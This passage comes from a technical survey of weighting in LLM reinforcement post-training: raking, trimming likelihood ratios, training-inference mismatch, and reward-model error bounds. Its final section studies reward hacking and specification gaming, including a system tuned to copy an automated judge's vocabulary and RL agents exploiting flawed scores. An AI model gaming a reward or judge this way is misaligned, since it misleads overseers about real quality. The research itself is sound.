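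With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the rule reached 57.4% accuracy on the MATH-500 test, compared with 52.2% for equal weights. The original model had scored 56.4%, so most of the gain over equal weights came from avoiding the damage that equal-weight fine-tuning did. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, both methods scored 24.2%. The rule doesn't fix each subject's total weight, so the balance between subjects drifts as the model improves faster in some than in others.

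Setting each subject's total weight wouldn't set its influence on training either. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained models on several tasks with GRPO, sampling every task equally often. On Qwen2.5-7B, the squared length of the gradient was up to 15 times as large for programming as for mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. In a second mixture, it was up to 33 times as large for simple arithmetic as for harder mathematics, which means the gradient was up to about 5.7 times as long.

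Larger gradients didn't mean faster learning. Programming had one of the smallest improvements in reward, and arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. Sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons. Wu and colleagues could not explain the differences in gradient size by the lengths of prompts or responses, the rewards or the advantages. They did not study reward-weighted fine-tuning, but its updates also sum gradients from different tasks, so a similar imbalance could occur there. Giving each category the same total weight is a reasonable starting point, but a trainer who wants the categories to have equal influence would also have to measure each category's gradient.

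### Empty cells and the choice of totals

Raking only multiplies existing weights, so a category with no responses stays empty. An empty cell can also distort the others. Suppose the 20 units of safety weight in the example all belong to short responses. Their weight must then rise to 50 to meet the safety total, which uses up the entire total for short responses. As an unintended result, raking gradually shrinks the weight of every short coding response toward zero, though after ten passes these responses still hold 2.2 of their original 20 units. If the safety total were 60 instead of 50, no set of weights could meet both totals.

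A cell with one or two responses is nearly as bad, because those responses must represent the whole category. The trainer can merge categories, drop one of the variables, or generate more responses of the missing kind, but only generating more responses adds the information that the batch lacks.

Survey statisticians usually take their target totals from a census. Henry and Valliant note in *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* that calibrated weights often vary more than the original ones, yet the estimates can be more accurate, as in the tax-return survey. Raking a small batch to match the known mix of prompts in the full dataset can bring the same benefit, because it corrects an accident of sampling. Raking to a chosen 50–50 split between safety and coding instead changes the objective, and that choice can't be checked against a census.

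For response length, one natural target is the distribution of lengths that the sampler produced before weighting. Raking to it removes any overall shift towards longer answers, so the reward mainly affects the relative weights of answers of similar length. But if longer answers score higher because they are more often correct, raking also blocks some of the improvement.

Refusals need separate target totals for harmful and harmless requests. With a single target of 10% refusals, a model could meet it by answering dangerous questions and refusing innocent ones. Even with separate totals, the result depends on how the requests are labelled, because raking gives a mislabelled request the same factor as the rest of its assigned category.

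## What happens when the trimmed weights are likelihood ratios?

Likelihood ratios let a trainer use responses from an older or slightly different model as if the current model had written them. Trimming these ratios biases the gradient estimate but does not change the training objective. In experiments with very old responses, capping or masking the ratios often only delayed a collapse in training. Taking smaller steps and sampling from a more recent version of the model worked better.

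### Why old responses need a correction

PPO and GRPO make responses with positive advantages more probable and responses with negative advantages less probable. They follow the gradient of the average reward, which is

E_π[A · ∇ log π(y|x)]

Here A is the advantage, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that makes the response more probable. The average is over responses from the current model π, which changes with every update, so strictly the trainer needs new responses each time. Generating them is slow, and a few very long ones can leave most of the hardware idle. Many systems therefore take several updates from each batch, or generate and train at the same time. PipelineRL does the latter and sends new parameters to the sampler partway through a response, so one response can come from several versions of the model. A setting k limits how many updates the sampler may lag behind.

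Likelihood ratios correct for an older sampler μ:

E_μ[(π/μ) · A · ∇ log π] = E_π[A · ∇ log π]

This holds exactly if μ gives nonzero probability to everything π can produce. The right-hand side is fixed at each update, so "bias" has the same strict meaning here as in survey statistics.

The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so it can be enormous or tiny. Suppose the model gives each token of a 2,000-token response a probability 1% higher than the sampler did. The ratio for the response is then 1.01²⁰⁰⁰, or about 440 million. If each probability is 1% lower, the ratio is about two billionths.

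Many algorithms avoid multiplying the ratios of all the tokens in a response by weighting each token by its own ratio alone. These weights vary far less, but the gradient is biased even without trimming, because each ratio corrects only for how its own token was sampled. The sampler also generated the text before the token and the rest of the response, which helped determine the reward.

### Why fresh responses can also need one

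Most trainers use one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute gradients. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters, because they round numbers differently or do the calculations in a different order. The difference grows when the generating program stores numbers in 8 bits (FP8 format) to save time.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* splits the log of each token's ratio into two parts. Write q for the probability the generating program used, and π_old for the probability the training program computes with the sampler's parameters. Then

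log(π/q) = (log π − log π_old) + (log π_old − log q)

The first bracket is the policy lag, which grows as the trainer updates the model. The second is the numerical discrepancy, which stayed near 0.02 per token throughout training with an FP8 sampler and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The lag grew a hundredfold with a sampler that kept its original parameters.

The two errors need different corrections. The average of ∇ log π is zero under the model's own next-token probabilities but not under the sampler's, so training drifts towards or away from the sampler even if every token has the same advantage. Score centering subtracts the average under the sampler's probabilities. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, accuracy with the FP8 sampler was 26.4% without correction and 46.5% with score centering, the same as training without any mismatch. With the frozen sampler, score centering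 alone reached only 12.2%, and adding ratios capped at 2 raised this to 32.0%.

A ratio is also only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, generated responses at sampling temperatures of 0.6, which made unlikely tokens rarer, and 1.2, which made them more common. (This temperature is separate from β.) Their software recorded the probabilities before applying the temperature, so the ratios and the effective sample size (ESS) did not reflect the change. Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, excluded unlikely tokens during generation but recorded probabilities from before the exclusion. They acknowledge that this makes their ratios approximate.

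### How each rule trims

PPO maximises the following quantity for each token, where ρ is the token's ratio:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function moves ρ to the nearer end of the range if it lies outside. The constant ε is often 0.2. When the smaller term is the clipped one, it no longer depends on the model, so the token has no gradient. This happens in only two cases:

- The advantage is positive and ρ is above 1 + ε.
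- The advantage is negative and ρ is below 1 − ε.

In both cases the model has already moved in the desired direction. Otherwise the token keeps its full ratio as its weight, so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 10 counts ten times. Some software prevents this with a second limit, often at 3, and TOPR does so by capping the ratios of wrong responses at 1.

GRPO uses the same clip but takes its baseline from the group of responses to each prompt. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, sets the upper and lower clip limits separately. GSPO clips one number per response, the geometric mean of its token ratios.

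CISPO has only an upper limit. It multiplies A · ∇ log π by min(ρ, 1 + ε) and treats this weight as a constant, so a token above the limit still contributes to the gradient. Truncated importance sampling does the same with a limit c, on either token ratios or whole-response ratios. Masked importance sampling instead gives zero weight to anything above the limit. M2PO masks the tokens with the largest squared log-ratios until the average squared log-ratio falls below a threshold.

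Tempering replaces ρ with ρ^α, where α is between 0 and 1. The next table shows the weight each rule puts on A · ∇ log π for five token ratios.

| Rule | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1.1 | ρ = 1.5 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO, ε = 0.2, positive advantage | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO or GRPO, ε = 0.2, negative advantage | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Cap of 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
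| Mask above 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Tempering, α = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 3.16 |

The bias of a cap on whole-response ratios is easy to write down. If g stands for A · ∇ log π,

E_μ[min(ρ, c) · g] = E_π[g] − E_μ[max(ρ − c, 0) · g]

The last term is the missing part of the gradient. It comes only from responses that the current model produces more than c times as often as the sampler did, and collecting more data from the same sampler doesn't recover it. Masking ratios above c loses more of the gradient, because it discards the whole ratio, not just the excess over c.

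Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues show that the tempered weight ρ^α, divided by its average, is the exact likelihood ratio between the sampler and a distribution proportional to π^α · μ^(1−α). This distribution is the current model at α = 1 and the sampler at α = 0. Tempering therefore averages over responses from an intermediate distribution instead of the model's own responses. For a fixed α, the average reward under the intermediate distribution differs from the model's by at most the largest absolute reward times the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions.

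The choice of denominator matters as much as the limit. Some PPO implementations divide by the probability under the model just before the current batch instead of the probability under the sampler. The clip then limits only the movement within that batch and does not account for how far the model had already moved from the sampler. With a frozen sampler, this version of PPO ended with 0% accuracy on Countdown.

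### The clip and rare tokens

With ε = 0.2, the upper limit on the ratio is 1.2. A token the sampler gave a 90% probability can't reach that limit, because its ratio can't exceed 1.11, but a token at 1% reaches it when its probability rises to 1.2%. The clip therefore acts mainly on rare tokens. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from DAPO's developers in which clipped tokens had a probability of at most about 15%.

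This affects how varied the model's responses remain. Let H be the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of its variety. Wang and colleagues show that slightly raising the score that the model converts into a token's probability p changes the entropy in proportion to −p · (H + log p). Rewarding a token therefore increases variety if p is below exp(−H), which is 37% when H is 1, and reduces it if p is above that.

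The clip's upper limit mostly blocks updates that would have increased variety by rewarding rare tokens, while the lower limit mostly blocks updates that would have reduced it by penalizing them. DAPO raises the upper limit, which lets through more of the updates that increase variety.

Wang and colleagues also tried masking tokens by their effect on entropy instead of by their ratio. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and masked the outliers among tokens with negative advantages. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 16.9% to 19.7%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems.

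### A sampler with one favourite action

Capped ratios can mislead most when the sampler almost always takes the same action. *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning* (2023) uses this case to argue against hard caps. Suppose a sampler takes action A 99% of the time and action B 1% of the time, with rewards of 0.5 for A and 1 for B. A policy that always takes B has a ratio of 100 on every logged B. The uncapped weighted average is 0.01 × 100 × 1 = 1, which is correct.

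With a cap of 2, the same policy appears to be worth 0.01 × 2 × 1 = 0.02, while always taking A appears to be worth 0.5. The policy with the highest capped estimate takes B 2% of the time. Maximising this estimate therefore moves a policy that already prefers B almost back to the sampler. The same would happen with every other rarely sampled action.

Subtracting a baseline changes this result. With a baseline of 0.5, action A has an advantage of 0 and B has an advantage of 0.5. The capped estimate then rises until B reaches 2% and is flat afterwards, so training stalls instead of reversing. Rules that treat the capped weight as a constant, such as CISPO, still update the policy in the right direction, but weakly: once the policy takes B half the time, the update is 1/25 of its correct size. GRPO and similar methods subtract the group's average reward, so for them the more likely harm is slow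 progress on rare good responses.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) tested whether a policy trained on hospital records would choose anti-clotting treatments better than physicians did. The records covered 44,894 Korean stroke patients and six treatments, and the most common treatment was given 35 times as often as the rarest. With likelihood ratios as weights, the ESS was 0.21% of the sample, or about 94 patients. Rhee ruled out ratio-based estimates and modeled patients' expected outcomes instead. Capping the weights would have raised the ESS, but only by reducing the influence of the few patients whose treatment best matched the new policy.

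### Smaller steps when the effective sample size falls

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics while the sampler lagged by up to ten updates. They weighted each response by the product of its token ratios, capped at 8. The ESS fraction fell first, then the divergence between the model and the sampler shot up and accuracy dropped sharply. A smaller model trained on school mathematics at a lag of up to 12 showed the same pattern.

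Their remedy, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), makes the learning rate depend on the ESS:

learning rate = usual rate × √(ESS fraction / ESS fraction with fresh responses)

The square root comes from a rule of thumb for Adam and similar optimisers, that a batch k times as large allows a learning rate √k times as high. If the ESS fraction falls from 1 to 0.04, the learning rate falls to a fifth of its original value. VCPO computes the ESS from the ratios before capping, so capping doesn't inflate it. It also uses the noise-minimising baseline described earlier.

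| Task and maximum lag | Accuracy, no lag | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU-hours, no lag | GPU-hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500, 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025 with tools, 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

VCPO matched the results of training without lag while using far fewer resources, and remained stable even at a lag of 128 updates. In the AIME test, even fresh responses had an ESS fraction of only 0.55, because the two programs computed different probabilities for many tokens in the long responses. VCPO uses that value as its baseline and slows down only when the fraction falls below it.

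Huang and colleagues also tested trimming without VCPO on Qwen2-1.5B at a lag of up to 12. They tried caps and masks at 2 and 8 on whole-response ratios, token ratios and geometric means. None reliably prevented collapse. Masks on whole-response ratios discarded nearly every response. Training lasted longest with a cap of 8 on whole-response ratios. Adding a small penalty for diverging from a reference model to that setup still didn't prevent collapse, and it lowered the peak accuracy. The test was harsh because the team deliberately used GPUs known to increase the numerical discrepancy.

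### A cap that follows the effective sample size

Fakoor and colleagues use the ESS fraction as the cap. Their method, P3O, adapts a 2019 algorithm developed for games and simulated robots. It computes the ESS fraction e over the tokens in a batch, gives each token with likelihood ratio ρ the weight min(ρ, e), and adds a penalty of strength 1 − e on divergence from the sampler. When every ratio is 1, e is 1 and the gradient matches GRPO's.

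Because e is never above 1, P3O also trims ordinary tokens, whose ratios are near 1. If the five ratios in the earlier table made up a batch, e would be 0.375 and every token would get that weight. The single ratio of 10 would shrink every token's contribution. In such a batch, using P3O is more like taking a smaller step than capping outliers.

In the main test, Qwen3-8B-Base was trained in 16-bit precision on responses generated in FP8. GRPO and P3O both peaked at step 16, with average rewards of 0.54 and 0.55. From step 22, GRPO's reward was below its starting value, while P3O's stayed above 0.49 up to step 35. After 30 steps, the GRPO model scored 2.9% on problems from the AMC mathematics competition and the P3O model scored 52.9%, compared with 22.8% for the untrained model. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, neither method collapsed and their rewards were similar.

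Each result comes from a single run, and GRPO's only correction for the mismatch was its clip. The test therefore shows that P3O can survive a mismatch that ruined one GRPO run, but not whether a fixed cap or score centering would have done as well.

Two other tests are less favourable to the idea that the ESS explains P3O's stability. In the first, GRPO collapsed at a sampling temperature of 1.2 and P3O did not, but the recorded probabilities didn't reflect the temperature, so neither method could detect the change and P3O must have survived for some other reason. At a temperature of 0.6, both collapsed. In the second, Fakoor and colleagues varied GRPO's clip on Qwen3-4B-Thinking with fresh responses. GRPO's final reward was 0.20 at ε = 0.2, 0.47 at ε = 0.4 and 0.51 at ε = 0.6, compared with 0.51 for P3O. The widest clip did as well as P3O's adaptive rule, so P3O's only benefit there was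 that it didn't require a search for a good ε.

Fakoor and colleagues also point out weaknesses of the ESS as a control signal. If every ratio is 0.5, the ESS fraction is 1 even though the model and the sampler disagree about every token. The cap can also change if the software splits the same responses into batches differently.

### Tempering to a target

TETPO, a method by Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, keeps the ESS for each prompt above a target. For each group of eight responses, it finds the largest exponent α at which the ESS of the tempered ratios is at least 85% of the group size, or 6.8. This resembles choosing a temperature for reward weights by target ESS.

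For example, if seven responses have a ratio of 1 and the eighth has a ratio of 20, the ESS is 1.8. TETPO sets α to 0.31, which reduces the largest weight from 20 to 2.5 and its share of the total from 74% to 26%.

TETPO then divides the weights by their average and applies the ordinary PPO clip with ε = 0.2. In the example, the largest weight becomes 2.1, above the upper limit of 1.2, so that response contributes nothing to the gradient if its advantage is positive. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that the clip can still remove a response from the gradient, even though tempering never gives a response zero weight.

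The experiment compared five methods on mathematics, with three runs each. One was GEPO, which divides the model's probability of a response by an estimate of the average probability over the group. Each response had a random lag of 1 to 32 updates. The table shows average accuracy over five tests.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.2% | 12.6% |
| GSPO | 39.0% | 16.1% |
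| GEPO | 36.2% | 16.2% |
| M2PO | 42.3% | 15.6% |
| TETPO | 44.4% | 18.5% |

GEPO's accuracy dropped sharply around steps 200 and 450, and M2PO's peaked early and then declined, while TETPO's rose smoothly. TETPO's lead of about two percentage points is larger than the spread between runs, which was 0.3 to 0.9 points. The comparison doesn't include a plain cap, VCPO or a fixed exponent, so a constant α of 0.3 might have done as well as choosing α separately for each prompt.

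M2PO came second on the Qwen model in this comparison but collapsed in Huang and colleagues' tests at maximum lags of 10 and 12. They suspect that their mixture of fresh, old and partly updated responses was harder for M2PO than the fixed lag its developers designed it for. But Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues also used mixed lags, so the mixture alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Refreshing the sampler

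Updating the sampler to the current parameters can add responses that it rarely produced before, which trimming can't do. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* tests this on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The sampler kept its original parameters for all 40 training steps unless a rule triggered an update. The paper measures the distance between each final model and one trained on fresh responses, then divides it by the distance between two independent runs on fresh responses.

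With token ratios capped at 2 and no sampler refresh, this distance began to grow at step 11, when the ESS fraction fell below one half. By step 30 it was 152 times the normal distance between runs. Refreshing the sampler whenever the ESS fraction fell below one half kept the distance below 3 at every checkpoint.

| Method | Distance at step 40 | Accuracy at step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 33.4% |
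| Capped ratios | 115 | 0.5% |
| Capped ratios with refresh | 2.6 | 36.6% |
| Combined correction with refresh | 0.6 | 51.9% |
| Fresh responses throughout | 1.0 | 57.6% |

The combined correction uses a PPO clip for the policy lag and a form of score centering for the numerical discrepancy. It needed one refresh per run, while capped ratios needed two to five. Even with refreshes, one of the three runs with capped ratios collapsed, which explains their low average. The combined correction takes about twice as long per step, mostly because the trainer has to recompute probabilities with the sampler's parameters.

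Without refreshes, two of the three runs with the combined correction also collapsed, yet their distance stayed near 1. The paper measures distance on text that the sampler wrote, and these models had gone wrong on text that the sampler rarely writes. In the models' own responses, about 90% of the divergence from the original model came from tokens that the original model gave a probability below 0.1%. Before the collapse, such tokens accounted for at most 14%. No reweighting of old responses would reliably reveal this kind of change, so a trainer with a lagging sampler also has to check what the current model writes.

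On an 8-billion-parameter model with a frozen sampler, capped ratios reached 51.0%, VCPO 42.6% and M2PO 0%, compared with 55.3% for fresh responses. These are single runs, and VCPO was designed for less extreme cases than a sampler that never updates. When the sampler was updated after every step and lagged by at most four updates, capped ratios alone reached 52.9% on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, close to the 56.8% for fresh responses, so a simple cap may be enough at such short lags.

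### Does a low effective sample size cause collapse?

The ESS falls before training collapses, but this doesn't show that the fall causes the collapse. As a model moves away from its sampler, the likelihood ratios spread out and the ESS falls, whether or not the change harms training.

Some evidence suggests that noisy gradients, which a low ESS indicates, contribute to unstable training. Huang and colleagues tested their noise-minimising baseline without changing the learning rate. The baseline only reduces noise in the gradient and does not change the formula for the ratios. Training with it was more stable and more accurate than training with truncated ratios alone.

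Other results suggest that unequal weights are not the only cause of collapse. A cap of 2 makes the weights in any given batch more equal than a cap of 8 does, and so raises their ESS, but it didn't delay collapse for longer. The extra bias from the lower cap may have cancelled the benefit of lower noise. Huang and colleagues also tried a fixed learning rate one tenth as high. This improved stability with an ESS similar to VCPO's, but the model learned more slowly and ended less accurate. A high ESS therefore doesn't guarantee good learning. Smaller steps keep the ESS high by keeping the model close to its sampler.

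The evidence fits a feedback loop better than a one-way cause. Each update moves the model away from the sampler, and the greater lag makes the next gradient more biased or noisy, which can move the model further still. The mismatch paper tests for such a loop by comparing score centering with capped ratios at two learning rates. A constant bias would make the extra movement under score centering grow in proportion to the learning rate times the number of steps. The measured movement also had a positive squared term in all six fits, as a loop would produce. This evidence comes from one small model with a frozen sampler, and it bears more on the bias that score centering leaves than on noise.

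On long responses, the FP8 sampler's numerical discrepancies added up to 8.9 in the log of the whole-response ratio, a factor of about 7,000. Training with score centering still worked as well as training on fresh responses from an exact sampler. A large mismatch can be harmless if it stays constant and the trainer corrects it token by token.

VCPO and the refresh rule both respond to a falling ESS, but their success doesn't show whether a low ESS itself causes collapse. VCPO slows learning, which reduces future lag as well as the effect of noise, and a refresh replaces the old responses. A cleaner test would be to train on fresh responses and multiply their weights by random numbers that average 1. This would lower the ESS without any lag, so a collapse would show that unequal weights are enough to cause it.

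## Does trimming protect against an inaccurate reward model?

Trimming protects well against reward model errors that affect only rare responses, but does little about errors that affect common ones. Limiting the density ratio restricts how often the trained model can produce responses that the sampler rarely produces, however highly the reward model scores them. The limit also applies to rare responses that are excellent, so trimming can preserve flaws that are common in the sampler's responses.

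### Overoptimisation

A reward model is a network trained to predict which responses people will prefer. Its score is a proxy for the quality of a response and can be inaccurate. Overoptimisation occurs when the score keeps rising during training while actual quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this in 2023 in language models trained against small reward models.

Under the assumptions of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true reward either moves in one direction as optimisation gets stronger or has exactly one turning point, which the paper calls the "hacking threshold".

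Quality can also fail to improve while the score rises. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a system whose instructions were revised to score better with an automated judge. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new instructions copied vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

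Errors in a reward model do harm when they are larger on the responses that training favours. If the model overrates every response by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and training on it works as well as training on the true reward.

### A limit on the average error

Let d be a response's measured reward minus its true reward, and let e be the root-mean-square error under the sampler, so that e² = E_μ[d²]. A trainer can estimate e by having people grade a random sample of the sampler's responses. The average size of the error under the target distribution is

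E_p[|d|] = E_μ[ρ · |d|] ≤ √(E_μ[ρ²]) · √(E_μ[d²]) = e / √(ESS fraction)

where ρ is the density ratio p/μ. The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last step uses the earlier result that the limiting ESS fraction is 1/E_μ[ρ²]. If e is 0.3, the average error under the target is at most 0.42 at an ESS fraction of 50% and at most 0.95 at 10%.

A version of this bound is unaffected by any constant error. The average error rises from the sampler to the target by at most the standard deviation of d times √(1/F − 1), where F is the ESS fraction. Subtracting this maximum from the rise in measured reward gives a lower bound on the rise in true reward. The table assumes normally distributed measured rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.3.

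| Weights | ESS fraction | Rise in measured reward | Largest possible rise in error | Guaranteed rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = 1 | 37% | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Exponential, β = 0.5 | 1.8% | 2.00 | 2.20 | −0.20 |
| Exponential, β = 0.5, cap of 20 | 29% | 1.26 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Top 10% | 10% | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

At β = 0.5, the uncapped weights could leave the model worse than the sampler, while the capped weights guarantee an improvement. Without a cap, the guarantee is highest, at 0.67, when β is about 0.77. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) similarly finds that, for a softened form of best-of-n selection with an inaccurate reward model, its bound on true reward is best at an intermediate temperature.

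These guarantees describe the worst case, in which the error grows with the weight. If the errors are instead normally distributed and unrelated to true quality, only 9% of any rise in measured reward is error. In that case, the uncapped weights at β = 0.5 raise true reward by 1.82, while the capped weights raise it by only 1.15. The cap therefore helps only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

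### A limit on rare harms

The second guarantee makes no assumption about the reward model. Suppose no response is more than k times as probable under the target as under the sampler. Adding up the probabilities of all responses that cause some kind of harm gives

p(harm) ≤ k · μ(harm)

If the sampler causes the harm once in 10,000 responses and k is 20, the target causes it at most once in 500. The same argument applies to harms of different severity, so the target's expected harm is at most k times the sampler's.

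Jessica Taylor based the quantilizer, her proposal for safer AI, on this inequality. A quantilizer follows the same rule as a filter that keeps the top fraction q, but with a base distribution such as human behaviour in place of the sampler. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, where Taylor worked, reports that choosing from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as following the base distribution. Among all strategies with this guarantee, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected score. Capped exponential weights have the same kind of guarantee, and with the cap of 20 in the table above, k is 5.5.

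Taylor's theorem limits costs, but guaranteeing performance takes a further assumption. Very good actions can offset very bad ones in the base distribution's average, so a good average no longer limits how bad the selected actions are. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the theorem to a measured reward that may underrate some actions by up to c. The guaranteed performance then falls by c · (1/q − 1), or 9c for the top 10%. Without a limit on how much the reward can underrate an action, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

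Carey also tested the method by training networks to imitate the best-scoring fraction of recorded games, which is filtered fine-tuning. The three tasks each had a flawed score. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the goal was to keep moving forward without falling. Agents trained by reinforcement learning exploited the flawed score in all three tasks, and the filtered imitators ended with higher true scores.

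Filtering compared less favourably with plain imitation. Keeping the top 1% clearly beat imitating everything on the hopping robot, but filtering did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was video pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The pinball dataset had only 380 recordings, so the strictest filter would have kept about four.

### Why a KL limit is weaker

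A filter that keeps the top 10% of responses has a maximum density ratio of 10, an ESS fraction of 10% and a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats. A trainer could impose any one of these as a limit, but the three limits give very different protection against a harm that the sampler causes once in 10,000 responses.

| Limit on the target | Highest possible rate of the harm |
|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 0.1% |
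| ESS fraction at least 10% | 3% |
| KL divergence at most 2.30 nats | 32% |

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so making a few responses thousands of times as probable costs little.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues argue that this makes KL penalties too weak for training on a fixed set of human preferences. Their example has one prompt, four possible responses, and a dataset of n comparisons. The sampler gives a response worth 0.5 with probability 1/2. It gives each of two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, with probability 1/(2n). The fourth response, also worth 0, accounts for the rest. There is a substantial chance that neither rare response appears in the dataset, so the reward model may rate the worthless rare one at 1.

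If n = 100 and the reward model has made this mistake, a model trained with a KL penalty and β = 0.109 gives the worthless response about half the time, and halving β raises this to 99%. With the penalty that Huang and colleagues propose, the rates at the same two settings are about 3% and 5%. A much larger β would also protect the KL-trained model, but the model would then learn little from correct rewards.

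### Chi-squared preference optimisation

The alternative penalises chi-squared divergence, which determines the ESS fraction. Let C be the coverage coefficient, the reciprocal of the ESS fraction. By the first guarantee, the average error is at most e√C. For any positive constant b, e√C is at most bC + e²/(4b), because the difference between the two sides is a square. Therefore

true reward ≥ measured reward − b · C − e²/(4b)

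The last term is fixed, so maximising measured reward minus b · C maximises a lower bound on true reward. A KL penalty does not give such a bound, because KL can stay small while C becomes very large.

With a pure chi-squared penalty, the best weights are zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, as derived earlier. Huang and colleagues add a KL penalty because their method needs every response to keep some probability. The density ratio then satisfies

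ρ + log ρ = (r − λ)/β

where λ is a constant for each prompt. For high rewards ρ grows roughly in a straight line, and for low rewards it shrinks exponentially without reaching zero. If rewards range from 0 to R, the largest ratio is on the order of 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for a KL penalty alone. At R/β = 5, these are 6 and 148.

Their algorithm, χPO, modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. χPO replaces the log of the density ratio in DPO's loss with the ratio plus its log.

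The earlier theorem on coverage and the amount of data needed applies to χPO. With n preference pairs and a well-chosen β, χPO's shortfall against any given policy is at most proportional to √(C/n). For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the ideal solution and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so the theorem shows how the error scales but doesn't give a usable estimate of its size. Choosing the best β also requires quantities that the trainer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee without the assumption about the preference model.

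They tested χPO by training a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's summary over a baseline's, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
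| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was far more robust to a low β and to long training. But the same β doesn't mean the same strength of penalty, because χPO adds a chi-squared term to the KL term. At the standard setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods were practically equal, and this was also the best result for each. The experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates poor settings, and weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

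### Heavy-tailed errors

The case for limiting the density ratio is strongest when the reward model gives a few responses absurdly high scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed rewards, a model can reach an arbitrarily high measured reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while its true quality is no better than the sampler's.

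For example, suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. Raising their share to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Rewards above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ responses. Raising their share to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 15, but with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If reward-model errors produce these scores, none of the increase in average reward reflects better responses.

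A limit on the density ratio rules this out, because the first change makes some responses ten million times as probable. With k = 20, the highest possible average reward in this example is 4.1, compared with the sampler's 1.5. A cap also ensures that the exponential weights have a finite average. Without one, heavy-tailed rewards make the normaliser Z infinite, so the target doesn't exist, and in any finite batch the response with the largest reward tends to get nearly all the weight.

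Stricter filtering does not solve the problem, though. Kwa and colleagues also study a filter that keeps responses above a reward threshold. If the reward model's errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true quality of the kept responses returns to the sampler's average as the threshold rises, because nearly every response that passes a very high threshold does so because of its error. A moderate filter can therefore produce a better model than a strict one.

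Ordinary reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found roughly normal rewards. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026. They suggest that overoptimisation occurs in practice because the reward model's errors are related to quality, so whatever makes it overestimate a response may also make the response bad.

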